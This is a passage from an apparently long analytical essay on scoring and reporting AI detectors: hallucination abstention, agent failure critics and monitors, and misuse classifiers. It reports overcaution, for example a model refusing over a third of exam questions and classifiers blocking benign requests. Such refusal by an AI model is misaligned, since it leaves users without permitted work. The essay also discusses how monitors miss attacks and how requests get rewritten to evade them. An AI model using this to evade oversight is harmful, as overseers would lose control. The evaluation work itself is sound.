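Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models invent plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then has an expected score of

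$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. A wrong answer costs one point at $t=0.5$, three at $t=0.75$ and nine at $t=0.9$. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for $t=0.75$, but its formula gives 3.)

This is net benefit under another name. Answering is the action, a correct answer is the positive case, and $t$ is the threshold probability. The average score over $N$ questions is

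$$\frac{\text{correct answers}}{N} - \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Millard and colleagues even write the clinical weight with the same symbols.

For a detector that flags wrong answers, the positive case is an error and the action is to withhold the answer, so its threshold probability is $1-t$. At $t=0.75$, it should flag any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Withholding a wrong answer saves three points, and withholding a correct one loses one point.

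Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Score at $t=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | −600 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold flagged answers | 540 | 80 | 300 |

With 40% of answers wrong and a threshold of 25%, the policy to beat is withholding everything. For misuse detectors it is usually withholding nothing, because harm is so rare. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* expresses the condition for beating the policy of withholding everything as a product, the share of questions answered times the amount by which accuracy on them exceeds $t$. Here that accuracy is 540/620, or 87%, so answering these questions is better than withholding everything.

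The two traditions differ in how they choose $t$. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies between applications and users. They accept arbitrary or even random targets as long as the question states them. That is reasonable for an exam, but the developer of a medical assistant can't take $t = 0.75$ from a benchmark and has to decide how many right answers it is worth withholding to prevent one wrong one.

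Stating the target doesn't make a model follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At $t=0.75$, all 12 did worse than a model that never answers, losing between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. According to Moon, four frontier models in a later study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as $t$ rose, but they still scored below zero at 0.75 and 0.9.

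A developer can apply the target outside the model instead. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, recalibrated the probability the model assigned to the "correct" option, and released only the answers whose recalibrated probability was above $t$. At $t=0.5$, this method beat the "I abstain" line when Moon recalibrated on the test questions. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the method did worse than that line at $t=0.75$. As with guard models, the developer needs labelled cases from the questions users ask.

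### How researchers grade hallucination detectors

Most papers on hallucination detectors don't use a target like this. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, uses AUROC as its primary metric. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluates earlier detectors, uses AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the preferred metric in the endoscopy benchmark because it needs no cut-off and is less sensitive to how common hallucinations are.

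But whether to use a detector depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false answers and flags 20% of true ones. For the endoscopy model that was wrong 44% of the time, 84% of the unflagged answers would be right, so the detector would be useful at $t=0.75$. For the model that was wrong 77% of the time, only 55% would be right, and withholding every answer would be better. The detector could have the same AUROC on both models.

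Detectors with different AUROCs can also be equally accurate at the cut-off. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), two detectors had AUROCs of 0.978 and 0.960 but the same accuracy, 93.1%.

Some papers also report a rejection–accuracy curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are after the system withholds the most doubtful ones. This comes closer to evaluating a decision, because each point on the curve can be converted into a score. The next table shows this conversion for an invented detector and 1,000 questions.

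| Answers withheld | Accuracy of the rest | Score at $t=0.5$ | Score at $t=0.75$ | Score at $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 200 | −600 | −3,000 |
| 20% | 72% | 352 | −96 | −1,440 |
| 40% | 84% | 408 | 216 | −360 |
| 60% | 92% | 336 | 272 | 80 |
| 80% | 97% | 188 | 176 | 140 |

The best share of answers to withhold is 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the target. Papers such as *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) reduce the curve to the area under it, which loses this information. The area also depends on the model's accuracy as well as the detector. A detector that flags answers at random has an area equal to the model's accuracy, 60% here, so a more accurate model raises the area even if the detector is useless.

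*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) advises researchers to replace AUROC and calibration error with a curve showing how much useful output a system gives up to reach each error rate. A developer still needs a target like $t$ to choose a point on that curve. *BAS* (2026) keeps the penalty of $t/(1-t)$ but averages the score evenly over all targets from 0 to 1. Under this average, an answer with stated confidence $s$ gains $s$ points if right and loses $-\ln(1-s)-s$ points if wrong. A mistake made with 90% confidence loses 1.4 points, and one made with 99% confidence loses 3.6. The measure also allows uneven weights, so a developer who knows only that $t$ is between 0.7 and 0.9 can average over that range.

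### Re-scoring a published detector

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) checked a detector of invented figures in financial text against human labels. The detector caught 98.9% of overt hallucinations and raised seven false alarms, a false-positive rate of 13.0%. These rates imply about 54 sound outputs and, if the detector missed only one hallucination, about 91 hallucinated ones.

At $t=0.75$, releasing everything would score 54 − 273, or −219. Releasing only the unflagged outputs lets through 47 sound ones and one hallucination, for a score of 44 out of a possible 54. At $t=0.9$, the score would still be 38. The detector is worth using on these outputs, most of which were wrong.

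The detector could be harmful on a model that makes fewer errors. With the same two rates and $t=0.75$, it beats releasing everything only if more than about 4.2% of outputs are wrong. If 2% were wrong, in every 1,000 outputs it would save 59 points by catching errors and lose 127 by withholding sound outputs. However, six of the seven false alarms came from one model that had copied figures correctly but written them in a format like "$X million". Fixing that fault would lower the break-even error rate to about 0.6%, which would help much more than catching the one hallucination the detector missed.

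*The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a detector that catches 66% to 88% of hallucinations on three question sets, at a false-positive rate of up to 30%. If half of the answers were wrong, it would raise fewer than one false alarm for every two hallucinations it caught. If a tenth were wrong and its false-positive rate were 30%, it would raise 3.1 to 4.1 false alarms per catch, above the limit of three at $t=0.75$.

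Precision is enough for a quick check. An audit of *MAM-AI*, a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used a detector called Lynx, which had a precision of 36% to 57%.

The developers used the detector only as a first pass, and *MAM-AI* (2026) reports that it wrongly flagged many refusals and incomplete answers. At $t=0.75$, where the threshold is 25%, withholding the flagged answers would have been better than releasing everything, even with a precision of 36%. At $t=0.5$ the threshold is 50%, so only the higher precision would be enough.

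### When alarms make an agent worse

The scoring rule assumes that a true alarm helps, because withholding a wrong answer avoids the penalty for it. But when a detector predicts that an agent will fail partway through a task, the alarm triggers an intervention that may not save a failing task and may ruin one that was going well.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small language model trained to predict failure from an agent's steps. This critic had an AUROC of 0.936 on held-out tasks. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or let the action stand and added a warning. Each agent had 15 actions and at most three interventions per task. They tested both interventions with and without recalibrating the critic, giving four versions per agent.

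| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions needing several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
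| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

The critic never improved success rates on the first two benchmarks, and it lowered MiniMax's by at least 25 percentage points on each. The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the agent nearly always failed.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with two rates. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of failing tasks that succeed with the critic, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of successful tasks that fail with it. If a share $p$ of tasks fail without the critic, the success rate changes by

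$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In one run of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen failed 42 without the critic. The critic rescued seven of these and ruined 11 of the other 58, so $r$ was 17%, $d$ was 19%, and the failure rate would have had to exceed 53% for the critic to help.

All the traced disruptions began within the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen answered correctly at once, but after three interventions it gave the term in Chinese characters, which the benchmark marked wrong. MiniMax often retried until it ran out of steps, and the share of HotPotQA tasks it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

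The researchers conclude that the main problem is how agents respond to correction and that the critic's accuracy is secondary, but their data only partly support this. In the same Qwen run, 78 tasks had three or more interventions. At most 42 of those tasks would have failed without intervention, so the critic repeatedly interrupted at least 36 of the 58 that would have succeeded, or 62%. Intervening equally often at random steps gave 49% success, close to the critic's 51% in the same comparison. The critic seems to have been poor at choosing when to intervene, despite an AUROC of 0.982 for this agent. That AUROC was measured on single steps in a test set of only 21 tasks, and it is a poor guide to how often an alarm will go off at some point during a successful task.

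Vasudev and colleagues estimate that perfect prediction, which means intervening only on tasks that would otherwise fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points. For MiniMax, it would have turned a loss of more than 25 points into a gain of 4. Their stronger point is that even perfect prediction offers limited gains. Running each task twice and keeping the better result could add 6.7 to 11 points, given a reliable way to tell which result was better.

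### Alarms that come too late

An accurate warning is of little use if the task is almost over. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced monitors that read an agent's log after every step and score the risk of imminent failure. The monitors were trained to flag the last four steps of failed runs, with cut-offs then set to raise an alarm on at most 10% of successful runs.

| Benchmark | AUPRC | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged before the last four steps | Average share of a failed run left at the alarm |
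|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.900 | 7.9% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 0.696 | 8.9% | 19.2% | 10.6% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 0.533 | 10.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.557 | 10.1% | 17.8% | 21.5% |

(The last column counts a failed run without an alarm as zero.)

WebArena had by far the highest AUPRC, but its monitor flagged only 28.7% of failed runs at any point and almost none early, while the TerminalBench monitor flagged 96.5%. WebArena's AUPRC is high partly because of its base rate. Its runs average fewer than nine steps and mostly fail, so 36% of all steps count as positive, compared with 7% on TerminalBench. Random scores would therefore have an AUPRC of 0.36 on WebArena and 0.07 on TerminalBench. Recognising a failure at the final step also counts fully towards AUPRC, even though stopping the run then would save nothing.

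Whether the alarms are worth acting on depends on the action. Suppose an alarm stops the run to save computing, and failed and successful runs are equally long. On TerminalBench, where 32% of runs succeed, stopping would save about 4.5 full runs of computing for each success lost. Producing a success takes only 3.1 runs on average, so stopping is worthwhile. On WebArena, stopping would save 3.8 runs per lost success, but a success there takes 12.7 runs, so stopping isn't worthwhile. It isn't worthwhile on τ²-Bench either, which Huang and colleagues consider the clearest case for intervention. Two thirds of runs there succeed, so a success takes about 1.5 runs, and stopping would save only 0.6 runs for each one lost. A gentler response, such as asking a person to check, might still be worthwhile.

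The training target also affects how early a monitor raises the alarm. In another version of the experiment, with more WebArena runs, Huang and colleagues trained a monitor to flag every step of a run that would fail. When it raised the alarm, 40.1% of a failed run was left on average, compared with 3.5% for a monitor trained on the last four steps. False alarms rose only from 7.4% to 9.1% of successful runs.

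### Net benefit with a measured effect

Both studies suggest measuring what an alarm achieves instead of assuming it. Let $\rho$ be the share of true alarms after which the intervention rescues the task, and $\delta$ the share of false alarms after which it ruins one. With failure rate $\pi$, detection rate $\eta$ and false-positive rate $\varphi$, all measured per task, the success rate changes by

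$$\pi\,\eta\,\rho - (1-\pi)\,\varphi\,\delta.$$

Vasudev and colleagues' recovery rate is $\eta\rho$ and their disruption rate is $\varphi\delta$, so each combines the detector's accuracy with the agent's response. Dividing the formula by $\rho$ gives ordinary net benefit, with $\delta/\rho$ as the weight on false alarms. The threshold probability is therefore

$$p_t = \frac{\delta}{\rho+\delta},$$

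and a developer can calculate it from an experiment.

If the critic had raised an alarm on every task in the Qwen run, $\rho$ would be 17% and $\delta$ would be 19%. The threshold would then be 53%, and success would fall by 4 points, which matches the observed drop. With the same interventions, a critic that flagged 80% of failing tasks and 10% of the others would raise success by about 4.5 points. If $\rho$ were zero, even a perfectly accurate critic could not raise success.

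The most direct experiment is to act on a random half of the alarms and ignore the rest. The gain per task is the share of tasks flagged times the increase in success rate from acting on an alarm, minus the cost of the interventions per task. Randomising also controls for chance, since agents often fail a task in one run and complete it in the next, which can be mistaken for an effect of the intervention.

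Detecting a loss of 26 points takes roughly 60 alarms in each half, while detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 1,600. The pilot of 50 to 100 tasks that Vasudev and colleagues recommend could therefore reveal a collapse like MiniMax's but couldn't confirm a small improvement.

Success rates don't measure the damage a failing agent does, such as deleting a customer's files. An alarm that only stops the agent rescues no failing tasks and ends every flagged task that would have succeeded, but it prevents that damage. If an unstopped failure does as much harm as three successes do good, stopping the agent is better when its chance of failure is above 25%. This is the same threshold as for withholding an answer at $t=0.75$.

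## What an evaluation report should contain

Medicine already has a reporting standard for prediction models, a 27-item checklist called TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). Authors have to state, for example, what the model is for, where the patients came from, how they determined each patient's outcome, and which performance measures they chose. The checklist covers only disclosure, so a paper can report every item and still describe a bad model. PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a separate tool for judging a model's quality, risk of bias and applicability.

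*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* recommends reporting performance with AUROC, a calibration plot, a utility measure such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each outcome group. Van Calster and colleagues add that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, not by searching for the one with the best statistics. They consider ROC curves optional because, in their experience, the plots add little to AUROC and net benefit. Leaving out ROC curves suits safety detectors less well, because a company with a different base rate needs the detection rate and false-positive rate at several thresholds to recalculate net benefit, and a decision curve doesn't show them.

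### What developers publish now

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a misuse monitor with two tiers. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether to block the response. OpenAI reports the performance of the two tiers together on a deliberately difficult test set, which mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators and synthetic examples. Such a set is good for finding misses, but because OpenAI chose the mixture, the results can't show what share of alarms would be true in real traffic. OpenAI describes the thresholds for its separate misalignment monitor as conservative but doesn't give their values. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that the card for the earlier GPT-5.6 reports the misuse monitor's recall.

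The Astra card also includes an outside test that comes closer to what a decision requires. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. Astra's detection rate was therefore 16.7 percentage points higher, and its false-positive rate was 3.7 points higher. If 1% of such requests in real use deserved refusal, the newer safeguards would add about 22 wrongful refusals for each additional correct one. If 0.1% did, they would add about 221. Someone who thinks a correct refusal is worth 100 wrongful ones would therefore favour the change at the 1% rate but not at 0.1%.

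In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. In August, Anthropic announced an 85% fall in biology reroutings. When it redeployed Fable 5, it said that a new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding. These are all relative comparisons, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

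Anthropic has given one absolute figure for Fable 5, saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to the less capable model (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). An average like this can hide very different experiences. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, the model scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones it refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, although they came from an exam. The harm of a false alarm depends heavily on whether the system then refuses or falls back to another model, since Opus correctly answered at least that many of the refused questions.

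The table lists what several published results contain. A dash means the result doesn't include the quantity, though the developer may report it elsewhere.

| Published result | Cut-off | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harm of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio's test | – | 82.9% | 4.7% | – |
| Fable 5, early sessions | – | – | Below about 5% per session | – |
| Anthropic's two-stage classifier, trial | – | – | At most 0.05% | – |
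| Claude Code auto mode | – | 83% | 0.4% | – |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini probes | Lowest weighted error | Separate for each kind of attack | Separate for each kind of traffic | Weights that also reflect rarity |

None of these results includes a base rate or the precision in real use. Google DeepMind's paper is the most complete of the five.

### A specimen report for detector B

A usable report can be short. In the one below, a developer uses detector B to refuse requests for help with weapons. The figures are invented but consistent with the earlier example, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

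| Item | Detector B |
|---|---|
| Decision and unit | An alarm refuses one exchange. All counts are per exchange. |
| Base rate | 0.10% (0.08% to 0.12%), from 96 harmful exchanges in a random audit of 96,000. |
| Cut-off | A stated 3% chance of harm, fixed before the audit. |
| Errors | Caught 260 of 400 harmful exchanges, or 65% (60% to 70%). Flagged 96 of 95,904 harmless ones, or 0.10% (0.08% to 0.12%). |
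| Calibration | Observed-to-expected ratio of 0.80 (0.66 to 0.98): 96 harmful exchanges in the audit, against 120 predicted. |
| Ranking | AUROC of 0.911. |
| Threshold range | 1.2% to 4.8%, so one catch is worth 20 to 80 wrongful refusals. Reviewers thought most of the requests would give little practical help with a weapon, which sets the upper limit on a catch's worth. A few would give substantial help, which sets the lower limit. |
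| Net benefit per million | 600 to 638 catches. Refusing nothing: 0. Refusing everything: −48,950 to −11,488. |
| Review load | 1,650 alarms per million exchanges, 39% of them true. Staff read a random tenth, or 165. |
| Conditions tested | English text, one model version, traffic from one month. Not tested: images, or requests rewritten to evade B. |

The developer should attach the calibration plot, the score distributions, a decision curve with a logarithmic axis, and the error rates at other cut-offs. Someone who thinks a catch is worth 1,000 wrongful refusals, well outside the stated range, could use these attachments to find that B should run at a looser cut-off.

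The intervals show which uncertainties matter. If the base rate were 0.08%, net benefit would fall to between 470 and 508 catches per million, still far better than refusing nothing. B's miscalibration is also tolerable. B overstates the number of harmful exchanges by a quarter, so if that proportion is the same at every score, a stated 3% means an actual rate of about 2.4%, still within the threshold range.

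B's detection rate is less certain than its interval alone would indicate, because only 96 of the 400 harmful exchanges came from the audit. If the other 304 came from past investigations, many of them prompted by an older detector's alarm, they are probably easier to detect than exchanges nobody noticed. A careful report would therefore give B's detection rate separately for each group.

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on data from the population it was built on, from external validation, which uses data from a different place, period or setting. Auditing B on traffic from after its training is a form of external validation, while testing it on a held-out share of the training data is internal validation. Gao's eight-field contract contains much of the same information as the lines on the decision and the conditions, and adds a rival monitor,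 which here is detector A. With each detector at its best cut-off, B leads A by 250 catches per million if a catch is worth 20 wrongful refusals, but by only 62 if it is worth 80.

A company that supplies a detector can't complete the whole evaluation report by itself. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. A children's game and a forum for security researchers would have different base rates and different reasons to act on the same score. The supplier can report errors, ranking and the conditions it tested, but the customer has to add the base rate, the threshold range and the review load.

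### How the report changes with the kind of detector

For misuse detectors, the line on conditions needs the most work, because people change their requests to get past the detector. Buyers of tools that detect child sexual abuse material face a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some of these tools learn from real abuse images, while others rely on proxy signals and can miss images where the child's face isn't visible. Buyers typically can't find out which method a vendor uses or how often its tool misses AI-generated images, and they couldn't work out either from one overall detection rate.

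The line on conditions should also name the model version and the other safeguards that were running. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every variant refused all the requests in a test about evading screening when OpenAI's full safeguards were on. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused, unlike earlier models. A test of the whole system would have missed this change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks. When a model itself refuses fewer harmful requests, a larger share of the answers its output classifier screens are harmful, so the old base rate no longer applies.

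Nobody can supply the base rate for a deception detector, so the developer can report the break-even base rate instead. The developer should also state who labelled the test cases and what evidence the labellers had about the model's beliefs.

For error detectors, the threshold range changes most, because part of it can come from an experiment that acts on a random half of the alarms. A report that uses such an experiment should also give the number of alarms in it.

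### Objections to publishing

A published cut-off is nearly useless to an attacker who can't see the classifier's scores. Knowing that B refuses anything above 3% doesn't tell a user how to lower a request's score, and each refusal already shows the user that the score was too high. A classifier that returns its scores to anyone who asks helps an attacker much more. Some inside knowledge also helps. OpenAI's red-teamers can see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which the company says makes weaknesses easier to find.

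The results for each kind of attack are more sensitive because they would show attackers what B misses. Developers can give these results to outside testers first and publish them after fixing the weakness. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026, received updated versions of the model on 6 November, and published on 2 December. Waiting for a fix doesn't work if the developer can't fix the weakness. The developer may have good reason to keep it secret, but then the public can't tell whether a detector has a secret weakness.

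Base rates are commercially sensitive, because a company may not want to announce how many of its users ask for help with weapons. Leaving out that one line wouldn't hide the figure, since

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{share of cases flagged}\times\text{precision}}{\text{detection rate}}.$$

For B, this gives a base rate of 0.165% × 39.4% / 65%, or 0.1%. The company could instead publish the error rates and the break-even base rate, and let an outside auditor confirm that the actual base rate is higher. If catching one harmful exchange justifies 20 wrongful refusals, B is better than refusing nothing when more than one exchange in 13,000 is harmful. Confirming that the actual rate exceeds this threshold reveals very little about the company's users.

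Privacy promises can make the base rate hard to measure. OpenAI promises some customers that it won't retain their data, and says it therefore can't always give a detailed explanation when its monitor stops a conversation. An auditor trying to label a random sample of that traffic would have the same difficulty. The base rate for those customers may have to be estimated from other traffic, which could be quite different.

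Developers could also weight misses and false alarms in a way that favours their detector, since the range of thresholds can determine whether A or B looks better. Agreeing on the range before the test helps, particularly if outsiders take part, as clinicians did for the ovarian tumour model. Publishing the error rates helps more, because readers can then apply their own weights.

A developer has more room to make a classifier look good through how it labels requests than through how it weights errors. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", but its wider safety margin blocks some benign requests on purpose. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 harmless requests, 600 of which fall inside the intended margin. By this definition, it has 400 false positives. If the developer redefined the margin to include 800 of those requests,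 the count would fall to 200, even though the classifier would still block all 1,000. A report should therefore count every harmless request that the system blocks and show the intentional blocks separately. Even then, the developer's policy determines which requests count as harmful, and outsiders can dispute that only if they can read the policy.

Finally, researchers who run benchmarks want one number to rank detectors by, but the single numbers in use now can hide differences that matter to developers. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 79.9% on ToxicChat for the smaller version of that classifier. A detector with that F1 could catch 95% of harmful prompts with a precision of 69%, or catch 69% with a precision of 95%. A developer screening for weapons requests would much prefer the first.

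A benchmark could rank detectors by standardised net benefit at a stated base rate and threshold. Detector A overtakes detector B once a true positive is worth enough false alarms, so two or three rankings at different base rates and thresholds would be less misleading than one. Whoever runs the benchmark would still have to choose these settings, and most developers' circumstances won't match any of them exactly.

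Publishing the score and label of every test case would let each developer calculate the ranking that applies to them. Van Calster and colleagues did this for the ovarian tumour model, releasing their code and the estimated risk and outcome for all 894 women. The publishers of a misuse benchmark could do the same without releasing the harmful prompts, because calculating net benefit requires only the scores and labels. Readers then couldn't check the labels against the text.
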